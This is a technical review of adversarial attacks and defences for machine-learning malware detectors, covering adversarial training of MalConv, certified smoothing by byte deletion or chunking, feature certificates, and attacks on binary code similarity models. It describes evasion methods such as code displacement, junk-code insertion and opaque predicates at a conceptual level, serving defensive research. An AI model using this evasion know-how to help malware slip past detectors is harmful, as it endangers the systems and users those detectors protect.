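### Robustness to the same attack and to others

The table shows, in percent, how often each attack succeeded after one pass through the training data, and the detection rate on unaltered files. The rows for Disp and IPR training are averages over four networks, trained with one, three, five and ten passes.

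| Trained on | Disp | IPR | Kreuk | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files only | 90 | 26 | 84 | 96.1 |
| Random Disp edits | 78 | 28 | 80 | 95 |
| Disp attacks | 14 | 15 | 65 | 94.8 |
| IPR attacks | 81 | 10 | 83 | 95.4 |
| Kreuk attacks, 1% budget | 66 | 16 | 30 | 90.1 |
| All three attacks | 14 | 13 | 21 | 91.2 |
| "Greedy" files, 1% budget | 67 | 22 | 54 | 86 |

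Adversarial training worked well against the attack used in training. In the best cases, the attack success rate fell from 90% to 5% for Disp, from 26% to 6% for IPR and from 84% to 30% for Kreuk.

Data augmentation with random edits of the same kinds barely helped. Training on random Disp edits lowered Disp's success rate only to 78%, while training on guided edits with the same limit of five passes lowered it to 13%. Training with random added bytes reduced Kreuk's success rate from 84% to 79%, and random IPR edits had no effect. This is probably because random edits seldom change the network's classification, so they lead to only small updates, as the unaltered malware did in the linear example.

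Random edits didn't save much time either. Guided Disp and Kreuk examples took at most 20% longer to make than random ones, and guided IPR examples were nearly four times faster to make.

Disp training gave almost as much protection against IPR as IPR training did, but IPR training left Disp and Kreuk nearly as effective as before. One explanation is that Disp examples contain both rearranged code and filler bytes chosen to fool the network, whereas IPR examples contain only altered code. That would also explain why running Disp for more passes during training, which makes the filler bytes more effective, improved protection against Kreuk. It doesn't explain why Kreuk training, which never touches the code, reduced IPR's success rate to 16%.

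None of the three attacks fooled the network trained on all of them more than 21% of the time on average. This network also resisted Kreuk better than the one trained on Kreuk alone did. Lucas and colleagues then attacked it using MAB-Malware, a tool that finds by trial and error which edits get past a detector. The network hadn't been trained on these edits, which include renaming or adding sections of the file and breaking its checksum. Its robust accuracy was 49%, compared with 23% for the original network.

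That is a clear improvement, but about half of the altered files still evaded detection, far more than with any of the three training attacks. MAB-Malware uses unfamiliar edits and also searches without the network's gradients. Either difference could explain the low detection rate, and the experiment cannot separate them. Some of the files may also have been broken, since five of the tool's seven edits occasionally make a program invalid.

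### What the training cost in missed malware

The feature-based networks in the previous section became more robust but raised more false alarms. Here the false positive rate is fixed, so any loss of accuracy on unaltered files appears as missed malware. Out of 1,000 unaltered malicious files, the original network missed 39. The number rose to 46 with IPR training, 52 with Disp training, 88 with training on all three attacks, and 99 with Kreuk training.

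The IPR and Disp figures look tolerable. Training on all three more than doubled the misses, which is harder to accept because most malware a detector scans has not been altered to fool that particular network.

Disp training had to run long mainly to recover the detection rate. After 10,000 of the 55,000 batches, it had already lowered the attack's success rate to 21%, but the detection rate had dropped to 89.8%. The remaining batches improved robustness by another seven percentage points and brought the detection rate back to 94.8%.

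When Lucas and colleagues trained on Kreuk attacks with all three budgets instead of just 1%, the detection rate fell to 17%, and Disp, IPR and Kreuk each succeeded 94% of the time. The detection threshold explains most of this failure. If the network gives even a few dozen harmless files very high scores, the threshold has to rise above nearly all of them, and most malware, even unaltered, then scores below it.

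Still, the alternatives to adversarial training were mostly worse. Hiding a random 25% of the executable bytes from the network reduced the Disp attack's success rate only from 86% to 65%, and it cut the detection rate from 96% to 56%. Blanking out all non-executable bytes stops the Kreuk attack, unless the attacker disguises which bytes are executable. Converting every file to a standard form before classification works against the IPR attack, but the defender has to know all the transformations in use.

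### Examples that are not working programs

Most of the computing time went into keeping the altered programs functional, so Lucas and colleagues tried a method called Greedy, which drops that requirement. It estimates which bytes, up to 1% of the file, most affect the network's answer and sets them to the values that mislead the network most. The altered file usually isn't a program, so an attacker couldn't use it.

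Training on these files nevertheless lowered the success rates of all three attacks, from 90% to 67% for Disp, from 26% to 22% for IPR and from 84% to 54% for Kreuk. The network presumably learned to rely less on small groups of very influential bytes, which Disp and Kreuk both exploit.

The detection rate dropped to 86%, the lowest in the table. This fits the earlier concern about defending against impossible inputs, although later work on the same method suggests most of the loss was avoidable.

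### How much can 100 files show?

All these success rates come from the same 100 malicious test files. If an attack succeeds on 5 of 100 randomly chosen files, the Wilson method gives this 95% confidence interval for its true success rate:

$$\frac{k+z^2/2\;\pm\;z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n+z^2/4}}{n+z^2}$$

With k = 5 successes, n = 100 files and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. For 90 successes it runs from 83% to 94%, so the improvement against Disp is certainly not due to chance. The same is true of the improvement against IPR, where the intervals are 18% to 35% before training and 3% to 12% after it, and of the difference between 49% and 23% on unfamiliar edits. But this test cannot distinguish a 13% IPR success rate against a network from a 16% one.

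Lucas and colleagues repeated every attack five times, which averages out the randomness in the attacks but not the effect of which files they happened to use.

The best figures are also somewhat optimistic because they are the lowest of many. The main experiments produced 39 networks, including those saved partway through training, and the same 100 files were used both to choose the best network and to evaluate it. The paper also reports 9% and 10% for networks trained with ten passes of Disp. 5% to 10% is probably a fairer summary than the 5% in the abstract.

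All 100 files were 32-bit programs under 512 KB that the original network had classified correctly with high confidence. None was packed, meaning compressed or encrypted so that the code appears only when the program runs. The attacks can't edit packed code, but packing is common, and about 27% of the VTFeed test files were packed.

In a large enough file, displacement could move the malicious code beyond the bytes the network reads. Training could do little to stop this attack, which the size limit excludes.

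The experiments also assumed that the altered programs still worked. While processing 126,009 files, compared with 200 in earlier work, Lucas and colleagues discovered that their tools had occasionally changed the same bytes twice, which may have broken some programs. They fixed this and found no noticeable drop in attack success. That is reassuring, but running the altered files would test more directly whether they still work.

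These caveats limit the main result to unpacked programs, and mostly to attackers who use known edits guided by gradients, but they do not overturn it.

### Cheaper training, and cheaper ways to find the best network

Even with faster code, training one hardened network took up to 463 days of processor time. Testing it took about 17 more days on average, because each evaluation attack ran for up to 200 passes. To reduce both training and testing time, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) returned to the Greedy method in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*.

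Lucas and colleagues' version, GreedyBlock, puts the misleading bytes into one to five continuous blocks instead of scattering them, which is closer to what Disp and Kreuk do. It alters one file per batch instead of four and trains for up to three passes through the data. During training it also randomly switches off some of the network's inputs and internal values (dropout) so that the network can't depend on a few bytes. The altered files still don't run, so Lucas and colleagues call the method data augmentation, but it chooses bytes to fool the current network, as adversarial training does.

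The next table compares the most robust GreedyBlock network with the most robust networks from the earlier work. Attack success and detection rates are percentages, and the Disp and Kreuk results are for budgets of 1%, 3% and 5%.

| Trained on | IPR | Disp | Kreuk | Detection rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files only | 26 | 78 / 94 / 99 | 65 / 90 / 95 | 96 | not given |
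| Disp attacks | 13 | 5 / 8 / 11 | 36 / 55 / 71 | 93 | 117 days |
| All three attacks | 13 | 10 / 12 / 21 | 9 / 21 / 33 | 91 | 173 days |
| GreedyBlock | 10 | 5 / 10 / 16 | 8 / 15 / 17 | 96 | 11 days |

Surprisingly, GreedyBlock did better than training on all three real attacks, without lowering the detection rate. This suggests that the original Greedy method's poor detection rate came from details such as the number and placement of the altered bytes, and that robustness to these attacks does not require working examples.

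The size of the advantage is less certain. The strongest attack succeeded 17% of the time against the GreedyBlock network (95% interval 11% to 26%) and 33% of the time against the network trained on all three attacks (25% to 43%), so the intervals overlap slightly. Lucas and colleagues also picked the GreedyBlock network from 375 candidates, again using the same 100 files, whereas the earlier work had far fewer candidates.

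A smaller experiment on AvastNet, another raw-byte network, supports the general finding. Attacks fooled the best GreedyBlock version at most 12% of the time, while the Kreuk attack succeeded at least 87% of the time against the versions trained on IPR or Disp.

The "hours" in the title amount to about 258 for the best network, trained on a single server. Training on all three attacks needed far more computation, but more than 140 workers shared it, so it may well have finished sooner. The main advantage is that a defender no longer needs a cluster of servers.

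Attacking all 375 candidates took several months, so Lucas and colleagues looked for quick measurements that predict robustness. They used the size and smoothness of the network's gradients, its detection rate and threshold, and the success of the Kreuk attack, which takes about 5 seconds per file, compared with 487 for Disp and 908 for IPR. In one trial they discarded every network with a detection rate below 80%, ran the slower attacks on a fifth of the remaining 246, and fitted a linear formula to the results. Its predictions for the other networks had a correlation of 0.91 with their measured robustness. Attacking only the most promising tenth of those networks almost always found the best one, after 69 full evaluations instead of 375.

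Part of that correlation is built in, because robustness is measured as one minus the success rate of the strongest attack, which is often Kreuk. The correlations for Disp and IPR alone were 0.79 and 0.81, which is still useful. The predictions are better for rejecting weak networks than for ranking strong ones. In a trial that dropped the less promising half of the networks after each pass through the data, the correlation among the last 12 was only 0.06.

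### Raw-byte results since 2024

*RoMA* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to a related task, identifying which of 18 hacking groups produced a piece of malware. It used a newer version of MalConv and 6,360 malicious files. The training changes bytes in the file header, in unused gaps and at the end of the file, but never rewrites instructions. To save time, it takes only one gradient step per example, starting from one of 50 patterns of change that are learned during training and shared between files.

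The resulting network had a robust accuracy of 80% under a 50-step PGD attack. Training with four PGD steps gave 37% and took twice as long, while plain one-step training gave 10%. Without the shared patterns, the new method's robust accuracy fell to 14%. The resulting network's accuracy on unaltered files was 91.0%, slightly above the ordinary network's 90.1%.

These are large gains, but Sun and colleagues used only two attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, which are similar. The Carlini-Wagner attack was too weak to reveal differences between the defences. One network had a robust accuracy of 86% against Carlini-Wagner and 2% against PGD. An attack that doesn't use gradients, or one that rewrites code, would be a much better test of the 80% figure.

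*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, by Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), studies repeated rounds of adversarial training. The detector is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it reads features instead of raw bytes. They trained it on executables altered with MAB-Malware, the tool behind the 49% result. After one round of retraining, new attacks still evaded the detector up to 90% of the time. When they repeatedly attacked the retrained detector and added the new examples to its training data, evasion fell to between 0% and 1.89%. The tests covered three malware families, each with its own detector, and used the same tool for training and testing. The results support making new examples as the model changes, but don't show how well such a detector would work against a different tool.

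Ordinary raw-byte networks remain easy to fool. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same data and attacked them with black-box methods that insert or overwrite bytes. Some attacks added megabytes of content from harmless programs, whereas Lucas and colleagues' attacks on MalConv could add at most about 26 KB. In Ponte and colleagues' tests, MalConv scored 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines detection rates over all attack sizes. A detector based on features chosen by experts scored 0.80, although the two were almost equally accurate on unaltered files. A raw-byte network that reads only the first 100 KB of a file scored 0.79, possibly because much of the added content fell outside the part it reads.

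Ponte and colleagues left adversarially trained networks out of the comparison for two reasons. The fastest published version of adversarial training had taken 5.7 days to make three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, half as many as they trained on, and parts of the attack code were missing or unreleased. It is therefore still unknown whether an adversarially trained MalConv would match the feature-based detector under these larger attacks.

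## Guaranteed robustness for raw-byte detectors: smoothing by deleting or splitting bytes

The adversarially trained MalConv in the previous section missed about half of the files altered by a tool it had not been trained on, even though it had done well against three other attacks. A certificate holds whichever attack is used, so it would remove the uncertainty about untested attacks, at least for small changes. Two methods provide certificates for raw-byte detectors. One covers any kind of edit but only about a hundred bytes, and the other covers far more bytes but mostly when they are next to each other.

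### Noise and voting on images

Both methods derive from randomised smoothing, which researchers developed for images. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to every colour value in each copy, and returns the classifier's most common answer. A small change to the image hardly affects the result, because noisy copies of the original and the changed image look almost alike.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter calculated in 2019 how small the change has to be. If the classifier gives the winning answer on a share p of the noisy copies, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change shorter than R can alter the result:

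$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which is 0 at p = 0.5 and grows with p. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.99, R = σΦ⁻¹(p) = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, alters each value by 2.7 on the scale from 0 to 255, about a third of the usual budget of 8.

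Nobody can try every noise pattern, so in practice p is a cautious estimate from a sample, and the certificate holds only with high probability.

Gaussian noise makes no sense for bytes because a byte cannot have a value like 116.3, and MalConv treats byte values as labels. Straight-line distance is also unsuitable because it requires two files of equal length. Even if the length stays the same, inserting a byte near the start shifts everything after it and changes the value at almost every position.

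### Deleting bytes at random

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, replaced the noise with random deletion. Their method has four steps:

1. Delete each byte of the training files with a fixed probability, such as 99.5%, and train MalConv on what remains.
2. To classify a new file, make 1,000 copies with random deletions and take the majority answer.
3. Make another 4,000 copies and use them to calculate a lower bound μ on the share that gets this answer.
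4. Convert μ into a certified radius, or abstain if μ is below one half.

The radius is an edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another.

It may seem odd that deletion alone can protect against all three kinds of edit. Suppose an attacker substitutes r bytes. If the random deletion happens to remove all r of them, nothing of the attack is left, and the copy is one that the original file could equally have produced. This happens with probability p_del^r, where p_del is the deletion probability. In all other cases the proof assumes the worst, so the share of correct answers can fall to μ − 1 + p_del^r but no further. Huang and colleagues show that substitutions are the worst case, which means that the same bound covers insertions and deletions. The majority holds while the bound is at least one half, and solving for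 r gives the certified radius:

$$r^{*}=\left\lfloor\frac{\log\left(\tfrac{3}{2}-\mu\right)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

With μ = 0.9 and p_del = 0.995, this is log 0.6 / log 0.995 = 101.9, so the certificate covers 101 bytes. Deletion removes all 101 edited bytes from 60.3% of copies. The share of correct answers can therefore drop by at most 39.7 percentage points, from 90% to 50.3%, and one more edit could take it just below 50%.

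The formula also sets a ceiling. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the radius at this deletion rate is only 138 bytes.

### 91% certified accuracy at 128 bytes

Huang and colleagues ran most of their tests on Sleipnir2, a collection of about 69,500 Windows programs modeled on the one Al-Dujaili and colleagues used. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, the smoothed MalConv classified 96.5% of unaltered test files correctly, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary MalConv. Its certified accuracy at 128 bytes was 91%, meaning it classified 91% of the test files correctly with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. Each certificate holds with probability at least 95%.

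It is surprising that a detector can work with only one byte in 200. The 1,000 copies together contain over 99% of the file, but the network processes each copy separately. Huang and colleagues suggest that the datasets may be easy to classify from clues that survive deletion, such as file size or byte frequencies.

VTFeed, the collection that Lucas and colleagues used for adversarial training, was harder. Clean accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% with 97% deletion and to 86.9% with 99% deletion, where the largest certifiable radius is 68 bytes. A radius of 128 bytes needs an even higher deletion rate, for which no VTFeed results are reported, so the 91% should not be taken as typical.

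A defender can obtain larger certified radii for malware by accepting smaller ones for harmless files. If the detector flags a file whenever at least 5% of its copies look malicious, the median radius for malware rises from 137 bytes to 578, while the radius for harmless files falls from 137 to 10. Huang and colleagues kept false positives at 0.5% by making it harder for the network to label each copy malicious. The exchange seems worthwhile, since attackers rarely want a harmless program flagged.

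### Too small for most attacks

One percent of a 500 KB file is about 5,000 bytes, 36 times the ceiling of 138 bytes. A unanimous vote could certify 5,000 bytes only if the deletion rate were about 99.986%, which would leave the network about 69 bytes of the file. At 99.9%, accuracy on Sleipnir2 had already fallen to 83.7%.

Huang and colleagues measured how much published attacks change a file. Two that edit only the file header had median edit distances of 17 and 58 bytes. The displacement attack (Disp) changed 17.2 KB, Slack, which fills unused space in the file, changed 34.7 KB, and GAMMA, which adds sections copied from harmless programs, changed 2.1 MB. Only the header attacks are small enough for a certificate to cover, and they were hardly a threat to this network, since they fooled the unprotected MalConv at most 1% of the time. Small edits can matter more for other detectors. In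 a sample of VTFeed files, 83% of the matches found by YARA, a widely used rule-based tool, depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

Smoothing can also help beyond the certified radius, but not reliably. With 97% deletion, success rates on VTFeed fell from 94.1% to 74.5% for white-box Disp attacks and from 96.0% to 43.9% for Slack, but rose from 76.2% to 100% for GAMMA. On Sleipnir2, by contrast, Slack was more successful against the smoothed network and GAMMA was less successful. Adversarial training reduced Disp's success much further, though in an easier test that limited how much the file could grow.

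*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a later method from the same group, deletes a larger share of long inputs, so that they keep about as many elements as an input of average length. On four collections of text, this increased the mean certified radius by over 50% on average and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The experiments used only text. Executables also vary greatly in length, so the idea might help there, but a 50% increase would still leave the radius far below 5,000 bytes.

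### Splitting the file into chunks

Most attacks that add content put it in a few continuous blocks. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) rely on this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, which adapts a defence against image attacks that alter a single patch. They train a network on randomly placed chunks of, for example, 512 bytes. To classify a file, they split it into consecutive chunks, classify each one and take the majority answer, with ties counting as malware. This stage involves no randomness, hence the "(de)" in the title. The network classifies every chunk, so nothing has to be estimated and the certificate is certain.

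An altered block of p bytes can touch at most Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1 chunks of size z. Each of them may switch from "malware" to "harmless", which reduces the majority by two, so the answer is safe if

$$n_{\text{malware}}\ge n_{\text{harmless}}+2\Delta$$

where the two n are the numbers of chunks with each answer. For inserted content, the condition has Δ instead of 2Δ, because new chunks add answers without replacing old ones.

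A 500,000-byte file has 977 chunks of 512 bytes. If the network classifies 800 of them as malicious and 177 as harmless, altering a block of 5,000 bytes affects at most 11 chunks, which leaves at least 789 malicious votes against 188 harmless ones. The malicious majority would remain after changes to any block of up to 158,720 bytes, nearly a third of the file, or after an insertion of about 318,000 bytes.

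Content inserted in the middle of a file would shift everything after it and change all the later chunks. Gibert and colleagues therefore pad the header and each section with zeros to a whole number of chunks before splitting. This keeps the other sections in place as long as the attacker adds content at the end of a section, between sections, in a new section or at the end of the file. An instruction inserted in the middle of the code still shifts the rest of that section.

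Scattered changes are also a problem because, in the example, changing one byte in each of 312 chunks could be enough to reverse the majority. The guarantee is therefore much larger than that of random deletion for the attacks it covers, but it covers fewer attacks.

### Results against actual attacks

Gibert and colleagues used 77,102 Windows programs of up to 1 MB from the BODMAS collection. MalConv with 512-byte chunks had a clean accuracy of 96.1%, compared with 97.0% for ordinary MalConv. Its certified accuracy was 95.4% when the altered block was 1% of the file, 93.5% at 10%, 85.2% at 25%, and necessarily zero at 50%. For insertions, certified accuracy was 94.9% when the inserted bytes equaled 10% of the file's size, 85.6% at 50%, and zero at 100%. These accuracies were not measured at a fixed false positive rate, so it is unclear how many more false alarms the defense causes.

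They then attacked 500 malicious files with black-box methods. The table gives the percentage that each version of MalConv still detected. The last column is the guaranteed minimum for any attack of the same type and size.

| Attack | Ordinary | Random deletion (3%) | Chunks | Chunks, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 97.8 | 96.8 | – |
| Padding and Slack, 10,000 bytes | 85.0 | 73.8 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
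| 4,096 bytes inserted after the header | 35.6 | 77.2 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| GAMMA, ten sections | 26.2 | 91.8 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| Enlarged gaps between sections | 22.2 | 68.6 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| All of these combined | 33.0 | 66.0 | 85.2 | 81.6 |

Adversarial training cannot provide the guarantee in the last column. A stronger version of GAMMA might lower the 96.2% in this test, but no content placed in the ten sections could bring it below 93.4%.

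The comparison with random deletion is unfair because Gibert and colleagues deleted only 3% of the bytes, while Huang and colleagues deleted between 90% and 99.9%. At 3%, the formula gives a certified radius of zero, so the table shows little about how a properly smoothed network would have done.

None of the attacks rewrites instructions throughout the code, as in-place replacement does, so the method's weakness against scattered changes went untested. Gibert and colleagues did test its other weakness by adding harmless content to files. Detection fell sharply when the added content was at least as large as the original file, because harmless chunks could then outnumber the malicious ones.

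Large insertions probably also explain the poor results in the benchmark by Ponte and colleagues, where some attacks add megabytes. MalConv's robustness score fell from 0.18 to 0.14 with random deletion and to 0.11 with fixed chunks. The score of the network that reads only the first 100 KB fell from 0.79 to 0.61 with random deletion and to 0.58 with chunks. Two weaker networks improved with chunks, one from 0.01 to 0.19 and the other from 0.06 to 0.15. The smoothed detectors had these scores despite an advantage: Ponte and colleagues tested them only on files altered to fool other detectors, because attacking them directly would have taken too much computation.

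### The cost of voting

Adversarial training requires heavy computation once, before the detector goes into use. Random deletion adds little to training time (152 hours on VTFeed instead of 139), but it multiplies the computation for every file scanned. Certifying the VTFeed test set took 500 hours, or about 65 seconds per file, while an ordinary MalConv classified the whole set in 4 minutes. Huang and colleagues had not optimised their code, however. A detector in use could skip the 4,000 copies needed for the certificate, but it would still need enough copies for a reliable vote.

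Splitting a file into chunks takes much less computation than random deletion because each byte goes through the network only once. On an ordinary processor, Gibert and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds per file for chunks, 0.01 for plain MalConv, and 0.27 for random deletion with only 20 copies. Ponte and colleagues found that some chunk versions were slightly faster than the original networks.

### Edit distance and what an attacker can do

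Edit distance counts edited bytes, which is a poor guide to the attacker's effort or the program's behaviour. Adding a megabyte to the end of a file is one easy operation but about a million edits. Huang and colleagues defend edit distance as a reasonable proxy for effort in attacks that make many small edits one after another, since more rounds change more bytes. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) reject the assumption that attackers make only small changes, because nobody looks at the bytes of a piece of malware and its author only needs the program to keep working. Their argument seems right, at least for attacks like GAMMA.

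The measure also includes changes that no attacker could use. More than 10^606 files lie within 128 edits of a 10 KB file, and most of them presumably don't run. Covering files that don't run makes the certificate stricter than it needs to be, but nobody can specify exactly which files to leave out. Counting whole instructions instead of bytes helps a little. With 99.5% of instructions deleted, the median radius was 137 instructions, each possibly several bytes long.

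Changing a few bytes can change a file's correct label, for instance by reversing a jump that keeps malicious code from running. A certificate for a harmless file guarantees that the detector will also classify every file within the radius as harmless, including any malicious ones. This is another reason to prefer the lopsided threshold, which cuts the radius for harmless files to 10 bytes.

### Certificates for features

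Other recent certificates apply to features extracted from the file. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) describe each program by 2,381 features, randomly set groups of them to zero, add Gaussian noise to some of the rest, and take a vote over 50 such copies. They calculate a radius with the formula used for images, R = σΦ⁻¹(p), which requires noise on every feature. They add noise to only 10% of the features they keep, so the guarantee does not follow. If the features are plain counts, their example radius of 0.23 would also be too small to cover one extra section or string.

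The experiments don't show a practical benefit against real attacks either. Giri and colleagues altered the malware with a tool that rewrites its code, but the unprotected classifier still caught 99.80% of it. Smoothing made a clear difference only after they added artificial noise to the features, similar to the noise used in training.

Gimenez and colleagues propose a certificate with no limit on the size of the attack. They use features that the attacker's available edits can only increase and a classifier whose malware score never falls when a feature increases, so no number of those edits can turn "malware" into "harmless". In the earlier five-feature example, the weights for opening a window and printing a document could no longer be negative. The attack that added both would fail, but the detector could no longer treat either as a sign of a harmless program. Earlier detectors of this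 kind lost considerable accuracy.

The guarantee depends on a complete list of what the attacker can do. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of imported functions. The guarantee does not cover a malware author who has the source code and can remove imports. Proportions are unsuitable as features even when the attacker lacks the source code, because adding text lowers the share of every character that the added text doesn't contain.

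## Binary code similarity models: robustness that comes from preprocessing

Binary code similarity models compare two pieces of compiled code, usually single functions, and score how likely they are to do the same thing. *EXHIB* (Fan, Won and colleagues, 2026) lists uses such as searching new programs for known vulnerable code, grouping related malware and analysing patches.

The main task of a similarity model is to ignore edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, which is a useful extra for a malware detector. Compilers turn the same source code into very different machine code depending on their version and settings, and the model has to recognise all the results as one function. Obfuscators, which deliberately make code hard to analyse, produce even larger differences. Training data with such variation is easy to make. In *Attacking the First-Principle*, Sauger, Marion and colleagues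 (2026) trained models on 40 compiled versions of each function. If this kind of data augmentation were enough for robustness, these models should be robust.

### Recognising a function after an edit

Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fool Me If You Can*, tested six similarity models. They compiled 155 programs at four optimisation levels, which gave 620 baseline files, and made 9,565 variants with eight types of semantics-preserving transformation. These fall into five groups:

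- In-place edits (597 variants) rewrite code without making it longer, as the IPR attack on MalConv does.
- Block reordering (618) moves whole blocks of instructions to other places in the file. The program still runs the blocks in the same order.
- Semantic no-ops (3,020) are extra instructions whose effects cancel out, such as adding a number and then subtracting it.
- Junk code (3,020) is a run of extra instructions that the program always jumps over.
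- Obfuscator-LLVM (2,310), a tool that works during compilation, rewrites arithmetic, adds blocks that never run, or "flattens" a function so that one central switch selects each block.

A similarity model produces a false negative when it fails to match two versions of the same function, which helps an attacker hide known malware. It produces a false positive when it matches two different functions, which could help malicious code pass as something trusted. The five groups of edits mainly cause false negatives, so the next table gives each model's recall, the percentage of true matches it found, before and after edits from two of the groups.

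| Model | What it reads | In-place edits | Block reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | control-flow graph | 94.3 → 56.4 | 95.2 → 90.7 |
| Gemini | control-flow graph | 88.6 → 55.4 | 90.5 → 85.7 |
| Asm2Vec | instructions along random paths through the graph | 81.9 → 73.3 | 69.8 → 68.7 |
| SAFE | sequence of instructions | 78.2 → 50.9 | 76.2 → 69.5 |
| Trex | instructions, with training on short execution traces | 90.5 → 83.1 | 89.7 → 86.1 |
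| BinShot | sequence of instructions | 95.3 → 27.1 | 97.2 → 3.6 |

BinShot had the highest recall on unaltered code and the lowest after either edit. Its input is the instructions in file order, so moving blocks changes that input a lot. Moving blocks doesn't change the control-flow graph, which records which block can follow which.

Control-flow flattening with Obfuscator-LLVM reduced recall from 95.2% to 27.9% for Genius and from 90.5% to 29.4% for Gemini. Rewriting arithmetic with the same tool reduced their recall by at most 0.2 percentage points. BinShot stayed relatively robust to Obfuscator-LLVM's edits.

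### How much of this is due to preprocessing?

Uhm and colleagues conclude that robustness depends heavily on how the software prepares the code, which features it extracts and which kind of network processes them. This is plausible, but the six models differ in all these respects, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one.

Comparing the two kinds of inserted code is a better test because the model stays the same. Semantic no-ops at the start of a function lengthen its first block but leave the graph unchanged, and they hardly affected Genius and Gemini. Junk code changes the graph by adding a block and a jump, and it lowered the performance of both models.

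Asm2Vec showed the reverse pattern. No-ops sharply reduced its recall, but junk code barely changed it, probably because its random paths follow the jump past the junk, while every path runs through the no-ops.

Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *FuncFooler*, exploited this weakness by inserting instructions only into blocks that every path must cross. They counted an answer as correct if Asm2Vec ranked the original function among the five most similar in a large pool. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 8.3% on one collection of programs and 3.4% on another, although the attack made the functions at most 12% longer on average. When they inserted instructions at random places instead, accuracy stayed above 83%.

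The features do not explain everything, since in-place edits leave the control-flow graph unchanged but still reduced the recall of Genius and Gemini by more than 30 percentage points. These models also use some properties of the instructions in each block, which might account for part of the drop.

The recall figures may also overstate the models' robustness, because Uhm and colleagues made these variants without using the models' outputs to choose the most damaging edits. Random displacement edits were far less effective than guided ones against MalConv, and the same is probably true for these models.

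### Making different functions look alike

To cause false positives, Uhm and colleagues did use a model's output. They chose ten target functions and tried to make 10,366 unrelated functions resemble each of them. Their attack adds instructions typical of the target to the start of a function, after a jump that skips them. At each step, it tries several instructions and keeps the one that raises BinShot's similarity score the most.

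With up to 20 added instructions, the attack succeeded 79.5% of the time on average, ranging from 61.1% to 98.3% depending on the target. With up to 100, it succeeded at least 98.9% of the time for every target. Successful attacks needed about 15 instructions on average.

They then gave the altered functions to the other five models. Averaged over the ten targets, accuracy was 97% for Genius, 96% for Gemini and SAFE, 90% for Asm2Vec and 86% for Trex. Uhm and colleagues describe the transfer as strong between similar architectures, since Trex and BinShot both use a language-model design called BERT. But Trex still correctly rejected most of the false matches, and it is hard to tell how many of its errors the attack caused without knowing its accuracy on the same pairs before the attack.

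False negatives seem to transfer better. Jia and colleagues tested Asm2Vec, SAFE and a third model, jTrans, and found that altered functions that fooled one model also fooled another roughly half the time. False negatives may also be easier to cause. Capozzi and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* that Gemini, SAFE and a graph network called GMN were less robust to attacks that cause false negatives than to attacks that cause false positives.

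### Rewriting programs to a standard form

The instructions that fooled BinShot never run, so a tool that deleted them before the comparison would stop the attack. This would be a simple form of normalisation, which rewrites every program to a standard form so that equivalent versions look alike. (In source code, replacing all variable names with placeholders does this for renaming.) Suppose [z] is the set of all versions of a program z that a given list of reversible edits can produce. A perfect normaliser N picks the same member of [z] whichever version it receives, so for any classifier f,

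$$f(N(z'))=f(N(z))\quad\text{for every } z'\in[z]$$

Adversarial training makes this equality more likely, while perfect normalisation guarantees it no matter how many of the listed edits the attacker makes. The classifier may still misclassify z, but it would have made the same error before the attack.

Images largely can't be reduced to a standard form in this way. If any two images that differ by at most 8 in each colour value had the same standard form, then all images would have the same one, because a chain of such small changes can turn any image into any other, such as a photograph of a ship into one of a truck. Programs don't have this problem, because a chain of changes that each preserve behaviour always ends in a program that behaves like the original.

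Lucas and colleagues describe an earlier normaliser that worked well against IPR. It uses the same edits as the attack, but looks for the version of the file whose bytes come first in numerical order. For example, an instruction that subtracts −32 can be encoded as the bytes 131, 232 and 224, while an equivalent instruction that adds 32 can be encoded as 131, 192 and 32. Because 192 is less than 232, the normaliser chooses the addition, whichever version the attacker used. Against one raw-byte network, this reduced IPR's success rate on malware from 62% to 3%, without affecting accuracy on unaltered files.

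However, the search for the standard form is slow. Two edits that each move a file further from the lowest order can together bring it closer, so a normaliser that accepts only immediate improvements can get stuck. In a trial on two medium-sized files, 2,000 rounds of edits and random restarts reached the same form every time. The test against IPR used only ten rounds, so it only approximated the standard form. A defender also has to disassemble and rewrite every file before scanning it.

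A more basic limitation is that the normaliser can undo only the edits on its list. No list could cover every equivalent program, because we could then decide whether any two programs behave alike by comparing their standard forms, and that problem is undecidable.

### Opaque predicates

Normalisation is much less promising against the displacement attack, Disp. A normaliser could in principle delete the filler instructions and move the code back, but an attacker can prevent this by putting the filler behind an opaque predicate, a condition whose outcome is known to its author but hard to work out by analysing the program.

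For example, the condition "x(x + 1) is even" is true for every whole number x, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. Code that runs only when the condition is false therefore never runs. An analysis tool could easily be given this rule, but attackers can base conditions on much harder mathematical problems. The attacker needs to know the answer to only one such problem, while the normaliser would have to solve any problem an attacker might choose.

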